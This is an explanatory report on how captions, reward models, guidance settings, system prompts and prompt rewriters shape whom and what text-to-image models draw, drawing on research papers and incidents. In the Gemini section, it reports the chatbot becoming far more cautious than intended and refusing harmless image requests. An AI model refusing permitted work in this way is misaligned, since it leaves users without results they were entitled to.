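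Microsoft has published the full instruction used to caption images for its Lens model. According to *Lens* (2026), GPT-4.1 captioned 800 million pictures, using about 109 words each on average. Microsoft instructed it to describe the main objects with their colour, texture or posture, their number and relations, the background and any visible text, and to identify "well known contents (e.g., landmark, celebrity, characters, popular dishes)". The instruction doesn't mention people's sex, age, skin colour or disability, so whether a caption includes them depends on GPT-4.1's defaults. The captions may name pizza more reliably than banku, depending on which dishes GPT-4.1 recognises.

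The instruction would not preserve Dr Mwangi's name either, unless GPT-4.1 recognised her or the photograph showed a name badge. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a report from the company Nucleus AI, describes a way to keep such information. A CLIP-based measure scores how well the web text matches the picture. Above 0.65, the team keeps the text as one of the picture's captions. Between 0.30 and 0.65, a captioner receives both picture and text and writes a fuller version that keeps names and context. Below 0.30, the captioner writes a new caption from the picture alone. This method can still lose correct names, because CLIP may not connect an unfamiliar name with a face. "Dr Njeri Mwangi, botanist" could score below 0.30 and be discarded, while a correct caption naming a film star would be kept.

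Developers disagree about whether to vary captions. Aubin and colleagues used four captioners for MONET, because a generator trained on one captioner's style may handle other styles badly. For a labelled diagram of a plant, one captioner wrote two sentences, another transcribed most of the labels, and a third listed an "intermodal cell", apparently a misreading of "internode".

To test the idea, Aubin and colleagues used four captioners to describe the pictures in the ImageNet collection, two of which they later replaced. They trained one generator on each set of captions and a fifth on a mixture. The fifth generator's pictures matched their prompts best, but the test prompts came equally from all four captioners, which favoured it. It had the worst FID, a measure of how far generated pictures as a group differ from real ones, at 8.0. The best FID, 5.2, came from a generator trained on the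 long descriptions of a single captioner.

The Lens team got a different result when it compared brief captions, detailed captions and an equal mixture on 130 million pictures. Detailed captions alone did best on GenEval, which tests whether objects appear in the right number, colour and position. Detailed captions describe these things, so the result is weak evidence about names or occupations. It also doesn't directly contradict the result from Aubin and colleagues, whose mixture varied the captioner as well as the length.

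Few users or outside researchers could replace the captions of a large dataset. Captioning took about 138,000 of the roughly 175,000 GPU-hours that went into MONET, or about 79%. Aubin and colleagues released the captions with the pictures, so others can at least check and reuse them.

### How captioners describe people

*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) found that people writing captions often mention race only if someone is not white, and interpreted this as a sign that the writers treated white as the norm. Such captions could teach a model to depict people as white by default, even if its training pictures were balanced. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of white botanists and 500 of Black botanists. Captions never mention that someone is white, but 400 of the 500 captions for Black botanists mention that they are Black. The captions that say only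 "a botanist" then belong to 500 white people and 100 Black people, so the model learns that "a botanist" is white 83% of the time. Adding pictures of Black botanists would help only slowly, because most of their captions would include the word "Black".

Captioners that never mention race would remove this imbalance, but users could then no longer ask for a Black botanist. Many older captioners omitted race even though no one had asked for this. Five of the six models in the 2021 study used no racial terms. One of them never produced "Japanese", which occurs 69 times in its training captions, but did produce "soaked", which occurs 61 times. The sixth model sometimes added racial or cultural terms where the human captions had none.

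Newer models can name such features, but they do so better for some groups than others. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the vision-language model LLaVA on FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by gender and race. LLaVA's answers matched the gender label in 96% of cases and the race label in 56%. The race match was 99% for East Asian faces, 24% for Latino faces and 8% for Southeast Asian faces. When the pictures included more background, the match rose to 52% for Latino faces and fell from 80% to 62% for white faces, so the background affected the model's answers. Race depends partly on how people identify, and a face may not reveal it. But if captions came from such a model, few pictures of Southeast Asian people would have "Southeast Asian" in their captions, and typing those words would give a user little control.

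Captioners can also add things that a picture doesn't show. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that models' texts about pictures of Black people included euphemisms for race and references to "overcoming obstacles". *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on synthetic pictures and found that mentioning a disability shifted their descriptions from visible facts to unsupported inferences. Telling a captioner to look for disabilities could therefore let users name a wheelchair in a prompt, but also lead the generative model to associate the word with pity.

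Using several captioners helps only with errors they don't share. *Hide and Seek* (2026) estimated how 79 visible concepts push ten captioners towards masculine or feminine words. In most of the ten, a tie pushed captions towards masculine words and a cake towards feminine ones. A mixture of captions from these models would keep both associations. The choice of captioner still matters. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compared captions of individual people in a LAION dataset and found fewer invented details in those from InternVL models than in those from Qwen-VL models, though every model made some mistakes.

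The language of the captions also limits what a user can name. Lens was trained only on English captions, but it accepts prompts in Chinese and French because its text encoder handles several languages. Someone who writes in French can still ask only for what the English captions named. According to *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025), English captions also reflect what English speakers notice, and translation doesn't remove this bias. Captions written with guidance from native speakers' examples improved a multilingual version of CLIP in German and Japanese.

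Deciding whether a captioner should name people's sex or race involves a conflict of values. In 2020 Google stopped attaching labels such as "man" and "woman" to pictures of people, according to a news report cited in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021). This protects the people pictured from wrong guesses. But if a captioner followed the same policy, a textbook editor could not ask the generative model for a woman botanist. The developer could instead use descriptions that the people pictured had supplied or approved, but only for the small number of photographs whose subjects can be contacted.

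## Preference tuning: whose taste counts as quality

Captions determine which features a user can ask for, but many pictures fit the same prompt. A generator given "a botanist" could draw a softly lit portrait among orchids or a grainy snapshot of someone kneeling in mud. Developers commonly tune a trained generator to produce more of the pictures that people rate as better. They have to decide which people to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

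### From comparisons to a score

Raters usually see two pictures made from the same prompt and pick one. A reward model is a network that learns from many such choices to give a score, r, to any picture and its prompt. Training reduces this loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_l − r_h))

Here r_h is the score of the picture the rater chose and r_l is the score of the other. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that several earlier reward models use this loss under different names. The loss is based on the assumption that a rater chooses picture h with probability 1/(1 + e^(r_l − r_h)).

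If the network gives the portrait a score of 2 and the snapshot a score of 1, it predicts that raters will choose the portrait 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 when a rater chooses the portrait and 1.31 when a rater chooses the snapshot, so training corrects the scores more strongly in the second case. Over many comparisons, the gap between the scores settles where the predicted percentage matches the percentage of raters who choose the portrait. If 70% of raters prefer it, the gap becomes log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

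The raters who preferred the snapshot have narrowed the gap in scores, but the snapshot still scores lower for every user because the formula doesn't account for who is viewing it.

### From the score to the generator

To tune a generator, software has it draw pictures for many prompts, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the generator to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original generator, which might otherwise learn to make odd pictures that happen to score well. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

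tuned probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose the original generator draws the portrait 70% of the time and the snapshot 30%, in line with the raters' tastes. With a score gap of 0.85 and β = 1, tuning raises the portrait's share to 84%. With β = 0.2, the share reaches 99%. A taste that 30% of raters hold can almost vanish from the output, even though every rater's choice counted equally. The developer sets β, and users usually don't see it.

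A reward model can also affect images without changing the generator. Software can generate several images and show only the highest-scoring one, or adjust the starting noise until the score rises.

### How HPSv3's developers chose and filtered ratings

Ma and colleagues, a team led by the company Mizzen AI, built the reward model HPSv3 and described its raters in unusual detail. They reported that 88.95% were aged 18 to 40. They therefore knew that few raters were older, and they present this as an advantage because it helps the ratings capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

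Applicants also had to pass a test of whether their taste matched that of professional artists. Twenty artists had judged 600 pairs of pictures, and an applicant had to match their verdict on at least 16 of 20 randomly selected pairs. Earlier projects set different standards. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes its raters as average people without training in art. *ImageReward* (2023) reports that its team rejected applicants who agreed too rarely with the researchers and other raters, and that 95.8% of the final group had at least a college-level education.

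Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and the HPSv3 team kept pairs with a confidence score of at least 95%. This score can be higher than the share of raters who agreed. In one published example, eight of nine raters (89%) chose the same picture, and the pair's confidence score was 98%.

Suppose a simplified version of such a filter keeps a pair only if at least eight of nine raters agree, and 70% of people prefer portraits to snapshots. About 20% of the pairs will pass with the portrait as the winner, and only 0.04% with the snapshot. People who prefer snapshots made 30% of the original choices, but the snapshot wins only about 0.2% of the pairs that remain.

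Filtering has a legitimate purpose, since some raters click carelessly. In another published example, the fastest answer took less than a second. The filter also applied to only 652,000 of the 1.52 million pairs used for training. The rest included 150,000 choices by Midjourney users, who had not taken the artists' test. Measuring the filter's effect would require retraining HPSv3 with the disputed pairs included.

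The instructions to raters may matter as much as who the raters were. Raters were told to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics, with the warning "do not only consider the text and image correlation". The instructions included no advice on how to judge prompts for ugly pictures.

### When the user asks for an ugly picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a conference paper, against tuning every model to one standard of beauty. To test how image models respond to requests for conventionally unattractive features, they had a language model rewrite 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Each rewritten prompt asked for two to four of these features, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a fearful mood. Ten image models then each drew one picture from every original caption and one from every rewritten prompt.

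Guo and colleagues tested reward models by giving them both pictures and the rewritten prompt. A reward model that accounts for the prompt should give the higher score to the picture with the requested features.

| Model | Trained on people's preferences | Chose the requested picture |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
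| HPS, first version | Yes | 83.5% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |

HPSv3 did worse than random guessing. The results for CLIP and BLIP show that the task was not too hard for a fairly small model, although these two have an advantage because they measure only how well a picture matches a text, not whether people would like it. HPSv2.1 and PickScore both started from CLIP models, so preference training probably weakened their response to the prompt, though much less in PickScore.

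Tuned generators had a similar problem. DanceFlux is a version of the image model Flux tuned partly on HPSv2.1 scores. In about 64% of cases, its picture from the rewritten prompt showed the requested features no better than the one from the plain caption. DanceFlux could draw happy faces on request but often failed to draw angry ones. Playground 2.5, a variant of Stable Diffusion XL tuned for looks, also followed the rewritten prompts significantly less often than Stable Diffusion XL did.

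A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore had no significant drop in success rate (p = 0.57), but Guo and colleagues counted even a slight advantage over the plain picture as a success. The tuned version's pictures from the rewritten prompts scored 10.7 on HPSv3, compared with 6.5 for the untuned model's. The tuned version seems to have added the requested features while keeping a more conventional look.

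Google's Nano Banana followed the prompts well. Its HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points when the prompt asked for unattractive features, while DanceFlux's fell by only 1.1. A generator can therefore make polished pictures by default and still draw ugly ones on request. Flux Krea, tuned to the taste of one company's team instead of an average, did best of the Flux models. But it started from a less processed version of Flux, so its success may have little to do with whose taste it was tuned to.

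Models did much of the judging in this study. Guo and colleagues used the language model that rewrote the captions to judge which picture better matched each rewritten prompt. They compared its judgments with people's and found a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high enough to trust the gap between 38% and 91%, but not to rank PickScore above the first HPS.

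By van de Poel and Kroes's definition, DanceFlux embodies conventional beauty, because its developers tuned it for that value and succeeded. Its trouble with angry faces is more likely a by-product.

### Attractive faces and typical botanists

Raters may also reward something other than what the developer asks about. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face, even when asked only about image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference, so a developer can reduce the bias by changing the question, but probably not remove it.

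Reward models pick up this bias. When Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of five preference-trained models, including HPSv3. They then gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The faces' average attractiveness, as estimated by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, contrary to the prompt.

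For the prompt "a botanist", bias about who does which job may matter more. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models' scores for pictures of men and women in various occupations with American employment figures. The models tended to score a picture higher when it showed the sex that mostly does that job. A developer that balanced the sexes in its training data could therefore bring back the imbalance by tuning on such scores.

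Abdel Magid and colleagues also searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted this noise to raise the image's score from a reward model and checked whether the person's apparent race changed. With HPS, 89% of the people who had not looked white at first looked white afterwards. The figure was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Part of the change may reflect the generators' own defaults, since the starting noise was unusual, but the large differences between reward models suggest that the scores also contributed. Because the experiment adjusted the noise and not the generator, it does not show how large the effect of tuning a generator would be.

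### The case for a majority default

A developer can reasonably defend a conventional default, because when a prompt doesn't specify a look, a picture that most people like will disappoint the fewest users. Most people who ask for a picture of a botanist would also consider blur a defect.

Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste by default, but object when it overrides an explicit request. Of the features they tested, they think only a lack of clarity might count as a technical flaw, and even then, photographers sometimes blur pictures on purpose. In their view, overriding requests treats users' tastes as mistakes and pushes them towards the majority's. Nano Banana's results support their claim that developers can allow unusual pictures without making ordinary ones worse.

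Their reply succeeds for explicit requests, because a default should apply only where the user has left something open. The majority argument is stronger for underspecified prompts, but only if the preferences are those of an actual majority. Raters who are mostly under 40 and agree with professional artists may not represent a product's users. The people depicted also have no say. For example, a textbook editor may be happy to get a young, attractive botanist every time, even though this leaves older botanists out of the book.

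### Whose opinions tuned text models express

Developers tune text models on similar comparisons between two answers to the same question, and raters' political views can influence which answer they prefer. Guo and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found ideological bias in text models. Buyl and co-authors found that the bias depended on the developer, Rettenberger and co-authors on the model's size, and Faulborn and co-authors on the tuning process. The title of Faulborn's paper, *Only a Little to the Left*, indicates a slight left-leaning bias. These findings suggest that the developer's choices matter, but not that raters' opinions cause the bias, since developers also choose different training texts and write different instructions.

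Other studies compare models' answers with surveys of real people. *AlignSurvey* (2025) found that general-purpose text models could not reliably reproduce survey results, particularly for underrepresented groups. It notes that models' answers often reflect the preferences of well-educated people who are active online. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reviews research in which models partly matched the dominant opinions in American surveys but distorted those of other regions and of some age and education groups. Asking in another country's language did not bring the answers closer to its people's views, and naming the country could produce stereotypes. The review attributes the American match to the training data and additional bias to preference tuning.

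*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports that a model's apparent politics can also change with the wording of the prompt. One questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of a fixed political position.

### Separate standards for different groups

Researchers can also recruit raters from many groups and keep their answers separate instead of averaging them. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues at Google asked 637 people, spread across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate how harmful they found 1,000 generated pictures, each shown with its prompt. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55.

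These differences are modest, and the team deliberately favoured pictures on which earlier raters had disagreed. Even so, the differences can change which pictures get flagged. In simulations with five raters per picture, of the 450 pictures tagged for bias, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed. Members of the same group also disagreed with one another, so a developer that recruits a varied panel and then averages its answers can still lose minority views.

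Another approach lets the people depicted set the standard. The three disability organisations that worked with Thieme and colleagues had already built libraries of good pictures. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a follow-up led by Microsoft researchers, a representative of each organisation rated AI-generated pictures from 1 to 5, with a target of 300 pictures each. The representatives rated pictures instead of choosing the better of two because they found it hard to compare different kinds of failure, such as a wrongly drawn braille display and a demeaning scene. The researchers then trained a separate scorer for each organisation.

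They tested the scorers on pictures from new prompts, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

This is the simplest form, which ignores ties. A τ of 1 means that the scorer and the representative rank every pair in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

| Organisation | HPSv2 | Best general-purpose scorer | Community scorer |
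|---|---|---|---|
| People with vision impairments, Kenya | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| People with dwarfism, United States | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

HPSv2, trained on general preferences, was almost useless for judging pictures of Kenyans of short stature. The community scorers did better, but their lead over LLaVAScore, the strongest general-purpose scorer overall, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. As filters, the community scorers kept 69% to 90% of the good pictures and let through 20% to 50% of those the representatives had rated bad. The same underlying model without community training let through 95% to 100% of the bad pictures.

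Each scorer learned from one person. The researchers defend this choice by saying that the representatives had consulted their members and had authority to speak for them. But the views of members who disagreed, such as those who argued about rural life at the Nairobi workshop, affect the scores only as far as their representative took them into account. A product that used several community scorers would also need a rule for pictures that show members of two communities, and the deployer would probably write it.

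## Default settings, system prompts and prompt rewriting

A deployer with a finished model still has to decide what happens when a user types only "a botanist". The deployer chooses several settings, often writes a system prompt, and may have another model rewrite what users type. Each of these can supply a default, which the system uses when the user has not specified otherwise.

Defaults matter because people tend to keep them. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), a psychology paper, cites two well-known results. When people were organ donors unless they opted out, 82% chose to donate, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. When a retirement plan was the default, 86% of new employees joined, compared with 50% when it was not. Later studies have found smaller and less consistent effects, though the average is still positive.

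People may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they take it as a recommendation. They also keep a default when they don't know it exists. A new employee can decline a retirement plan because a form mentions it, but a user who doesn't know that software has added "cinematic lighting" to a prompt keeps those words without deciding to. *Options to Design More Ethical and Still Successful Default Nudges* lists disclosure of the designer's intent among the features that affect whether a default is legitimate.

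The donation study also had a group with no default, who had to choose, and 79% of them agreed to donate. A deployer could test other defaults in a similar way by sometimes showing users several different botanists, asking them to pick one, and comparing their choices with what the system normally draws. This would show what users want, but not what botanists think of the result.

### The guidance scale

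Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method behind the guidance scale, the setting for how strongly each step pushes towards the prompt. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) calls the method a standard way to control image generation. During training, software occasionally hides the label or caption, so the network learns to remove noise both with and without one. To make a picture, the software combines the two predictions at every step:

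ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the prompt, and w is the strength of guidance. The network predicts the noise as ε(z, c) with the prompt and ε(z) without it. When w = 0, guidance leaves ε(z, c) unchanged. Many programs give the scale as 1 + w, so w = 4 appears as 5.

In terms of probabilities, guidance has roughly this effect on a picture x:

guided probability ∝ p(x | c) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

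The fraction in brackets compares how likely the picture is given the prompt with how likely it is in general. Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from other prompts. Suppose a model without guidance draws 70% of botanists as men, and men and women are equally common across all its pictures. According to the formula, the share of botanists drawn as men rises to 84% with w = 1 and to almost 99% with w = 4. If men made up 70% of people in all its pictures, the share would stay at 70%, because being male would no longer distinguish botanists from anyone else.

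Real generators follow this formula only loosely. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between a network's two predictions need not match any consistent set of probabilities. The example shows which way guidance pushes the output, but measuring the size of the effect requires experiments.

Ho and Salimans used two scores to measure the trade-off in a model that drew 1,000 categories of object and animal. The Inception score is higher when a classifier can easily recognise what each picture shows and the pictures cover many categories. FID measures how far the pictures are from real ones, so a lower score is better.

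| Guidance strength w | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 158 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 298 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 421 | 21.5 |

A little guidance improved both scores. More guidance made each picture easier to recognise, but the pictures varied less and, as a group, looked less like real photographs. Strong guidance also produced saturated colours. Ho and Salimans warn that losing variety could do harm in applications where some things are already underrepresented in the data. Their model worked from category labels, so its best value of w is a poor guide to the best value for a product that takes prompts.

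A developer usually recommends a guidance scale, and anyone who runs a downloadable model can change it. Some commercial services also let programmers change it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes a "cfgScale" field in requests to its image generator, along with a field for the seed. A company that builds an app on the service decides whether its users get a slider. Without one, a textbook editor who receives four nearly identical botanists may blame the prompt, although a lower guidance scale might have given her more variety.

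### House styles

Midjourney tells its users more about its defaults than a typical app does. Its *Stylize* page describes a setting that runs from 0 to 1,000, with a default of 100. Low values keep a picture close to the prompt, while high values make it more artistic but may leave out details from the prompt. Users can change the value for one prompt or for all of them. The *Raw* page explains a separate switch that turns off the "creative touch" the standard mode adds automatically. A user who wants a plain photograph of a botanist needs to know about this switch to get one.

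The model version is also a default. Midjourney's default changed from V7 to V8.1 on 10 June 2026, and V8.1 was the default only until 23 July, according to Crosley's *AI Image Generation*. A user who entered the same prompt in May and again in late June, without choosing a version, would have got a different model the second time. Midjourney said that the look of its pictures stayed consistent between the two versions.

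Users had some influence on that look. Midjourney wrote, when it released a test version of V8, that it was still working on the model's default aesthetics, and asked people to help by rating their pictures. It also encouraged them to use personalization, which adapts the style to each user's taste, and V8.1 requires a personalization profile. Personalization could answer the complaint that tuned models impose the majority's taste on everyone, but it doesn't help the people depicted, because the profile follows the user's taste rather than theirs.

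Models without a style setting also have a house style. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four leading open models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model had produced each image. The classifier was right every time on new prompts. People choosing between two models were right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

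Much of the difference lies in fine texture, which most users would never notice. Captions of the pictures are a better measure of visible style. A simple program given only the captions' descriptions of style identified the right model up to 69% of the time, and one given only their descriptions of the background did so up to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The prompts specified neither style nor background, so each model supplied its own.

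### When the model does not know a word

An image generator normally returns a picture even if a prompt contains words that weren't in its training data. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied what Midjourney draws in such cases. They wrote 130 prompts using terms that were unlikely to be in its training data, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, and Finnish and Tagalog words. They used version 6.1 with a fixed seed and a stylize value of 0.

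Simonen and colleagues define "default images" as similar pictures that result from unrelated prompts. Ten such pictures kept recurring in slightly different forms, including one of a woman with a bird where her hat should be. The Tagalog words for "child", "dog" and "fire" produced overlapping sets of these pictures. Other seeds produced other default images, though with some of the same motifs.

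To find out whether this happens in ordinary use, the team collected 757,728 pictures people had made from short prompts between July 2022 and March 2025. Software grouped pictures with very similar CLIP embeddings, then discarded groups in which many prompts shared a word or a topic, because two prompts about dragons should produce similar pictures. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, just under 5% of the collection.

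That percentage does not measure how common default images are on Midjourney, because the collection included only prompts of up to 25 characters and some lookalikes would occur by chance among so many pictures. None of the ten pictures from the first experiment appeared in the collection, probably because users' seeds vary. But the groups contained the kinds of prompts the team had tried, such as fantasy names and typing errors, so users do write such prompts.

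In longer prompts, the model mostly drew the words it knew and left out the others. A study with 48 people suggests that this failure is harder to spot. The researchers replaced "raven" with a nonsense word in a prompt for a woman with a black raven on her head, then showed participants the resulting picture next to the original prompt. Participants rated their satisfaction with it at 4.9 out of 7 on average, slightly higher than the 4.6 they gave a picture that matched its prompt exactly. A picture made after nonsense replaced "leaves and flowers" in the prompt got 2.6, and a pure default image got 2.4.

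There were only four pictures, so some of these differences may reflect how attractive each one was. Still, the raven result fits the simple explanation that people are dissatisfied when they notice something is missing, but don't always notice.

The gaps in vocabulary presumably come from the training data, but returning a picture anyway is a product decision. Simonen and colleagues suggest that an interface could mark the words that had little effect on the picture, or ask the user to clarify them. This would especially help people who write in languages the training data barely covers. Midjourney has released several versions since the study, and the researchers expect newer models to produce fewer default images.

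### System prompts in image models

Park and colleagues print the default system prompts of four image models. Qwen-Image's contains an instruction to describe the colour, shape, size, texture, quantity, text and spatial relationships of objects and background. SANA1.5's contains an instruction to write an "Enhanced prompt", with examples, one of which turns "A cat sleeping" into a fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill among red flowers. Neither prompt specifies what sex or ethnicity a person should have if the user doesn't.

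Park and colleagues wrote 1,024 prompts to test whether such instructions still affect how models depict people. They started with 256 occupations, then added a demographic attribute, then an activity, and finally had a language model expand the occupations into long descriptions. Eight image models generated ten pictures per prompt. A vision-language model labelled each person's apparent gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and a bias score measured how far the labels were from an even distribution. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores any attribute that the prompt specified.

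On average, the four models that interpret prompts with an instruction-following language model had higher bias scores than the four that use older text encoders. This is weak evidence about system prompts, because the models also differ in their training images, captions, tuning and size. The ranking also depends on which model does the labelling. With GPT-4o as the labeller, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no system prompt, scored higher (0.886) than SANA1.5, which has one (0.859).

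Removing the system prompt from a single model is a stronger test, since everything else stays the same. Park and colleagues did this with each of two models and also tried a remedy called FairPro.

| Mean bias score | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| No system prompt | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| FairPro | 0.844 | 0.790 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the scores by only about 0.01. For SANA1.5, the ethnicity score fell but the gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. These system prompts therefore explain little of the skew in the pictures.

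Park and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, based partly on how an image system interprets a prompt before generating the picture. They had the language model inside the system write out its interpretation of neutral prompts, and found more gendered words when the default system prompt was present. The demographic attributes in this decoded text matched those in the pictures in 64% of cases. But the text is only a probe that the image generator doesn't read, and some matches would occur by chance. For example, if 80% of the texts described men and 70% of the pictures showed men, the two would match 62% of the time even if they were unrelated.

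FairPro has the language model write a new system prompt for each request. The model first identifies stereotypes the request might trigger, then writes an instruction to keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest. A request for a male art teacher should still produce men, but of different ethnicities. The extra step takes about 1.6 seconds. FairPro reduced the gender bias score much more than the age bias score, which hardly changed in either model tested.

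A fixed instruction to be fair did not work. On the plain occupation prompts, it raised the score from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA1.5. A deployer that adds a sentence about diversity to its system prompt should therefore check the pictures to see whether it helped.

Even with FairPro, the scores stayed close to 0.8, so most of the skew probably comes from the models' training. Describing the scene in more detail doesn't remove it either. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) had four models draw people in 92 occupations with no setting, in a setting that suited the job, and in an unrelated one. Clothes, tools and demographic features associated with the job mostly persisted in all three. Three of the four models drew every dancer as a woman, whatever the setting. Naming one attribute can also introduce others. Park and colleagues noticed that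 the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

Anyone who runs an open model can read its system prompt and replace it, as Park and colleagues did. Users of a closed product depend on the deployer to publish the prompt, and usually can't remove it even if they can read it.

### A system prompt that changed a chatbot's answers

A system prompt can have a much larger effect when it directly concerns the subject of the output. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about baseball. xAI said in a statement on X that an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt had directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and said it would start publishing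 Grok's system prompts.

The explanation comes from xAI, and the incident was not a controlled experiment. But the answers changed abruptly and the model did not need retraining, as one would expect if the instruction was responsible. The users who asked about baseball had done nothing to cause the replies, and at first they could not find out who had. Publishing system prompts lets outsiders notice such a change, although they have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

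### Gemini's pictures of people

Google made a well-known mistake with a default setting while trying to correct a bias. In early February 2024, it gave its chatbot Gemini an image generator that could depict people. Image models often draw one kind of person when the prompt doesn't specify, and Google wanted to avoid that. Raghavan explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see a range of people.

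Users soon found that Gemini also applied this range where it made no sense. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) mentions images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to draw white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google paused the generation of all images of people.

Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that Google's tuning had failed to allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024) and promised better launch procedures and more testing.

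The first failure shows that a prompt can determine a feature without naming it. Neither "a German soldier in 1943" nor "a botanist" mentions ethnicity, but anyone who knows some history can infer the soldier's likely ethnicity, while the botanist's is left open. A rule based only on whether the user has named an ethnicity treats the two prompts alike.

Google chose to have its image generator show a range of people, but presumably nobody at the company intended it to draw Black Nazi soldiers. The result was still foreseeable, since testing a few historical prompts before the launch would have exposed the problem. Testers who mostly tried prompts for football players and dog walkers could easily have missed it.

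Raghavan's word "tuning" doesn't specify how Google produced the range. Engineers could have trained the model further, given it an instruction or used software to alter users' prompts. Unlike a tendency acquired in training, an instruction is quick to change and easy to publish. Outsiders could not tell from his explanation who had made which decision. He also doesn't mention any setting that would have let users turn the adjustment off.

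FairPro might handle such cases better, because it analyzes each prompt before requesting variety. But Park and colleagues tested it on modern occupations, so their results don't show whether it would work for prompts about Vikings. They also measured bias as distance from equal shares of seven ethnic groups, so accurate images of a fourteenth-century Norwegian village would score as highly biased, though they acknowledge that the right distribution depends on context.

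### Rewriters that translate and rewriters that add

OpenAI used a language model to expand users' prompts for DALL-E 3 because the image model was trained on long captions. Many developers of open image models now use a rewriter of this kind. *Boogu-Image-0.1*, a report from July 2026, objects that many of these rewriters add redundant or invented details that depart from what the user wanted. It proposes that a rewriter should be "a translator, not an enhancer" and leave an already clear prompt essentially unchanged, so that at worst it does no harm.

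Some of the Boogu team's examples fit this description well. A user who asks for "the animal that lays eggs and produces milk" wants a platypus, and one who asks for the result of 7 × 8 wants the number 56. The rewriter works out the answer and passes it to the image generator, which might otherwise fail. It also turns "five apples" into a description of where each apple is, because generators are bad at counting. In all these cases the user could compare the two prompts and agree that they mean the same thing.

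The report's main illustration is harder to call a translation. The user typed "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster". The rewritten prompt adds a dark navy chalkboard with three vertical sections, a book, a shopping cart, a rocket taking off and a footer. A poster needs a background and pictures, and without the rewriter the image generator would have supplied them. The rewriter's version looks better organised, but it replaces the image generator's defaults with the rewriter's, and a different rewriter might have chosen a white background and a falling apple.

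The team's test results also suggest that the rewriter contributes ideas. On a benchmark with Chinese prompts, the Boogu base model scored 8.1 points higher for creativity with the reasoning rewriter than without it, 3.1 points higher for following the prompt, and only 0.2 points higher for image quality. If the rewriter merely clarified what users had asked for, one might expect the largest gain in following the prompt. However, the creativity score may partly reflect correct reasoning, so this is only an indication.

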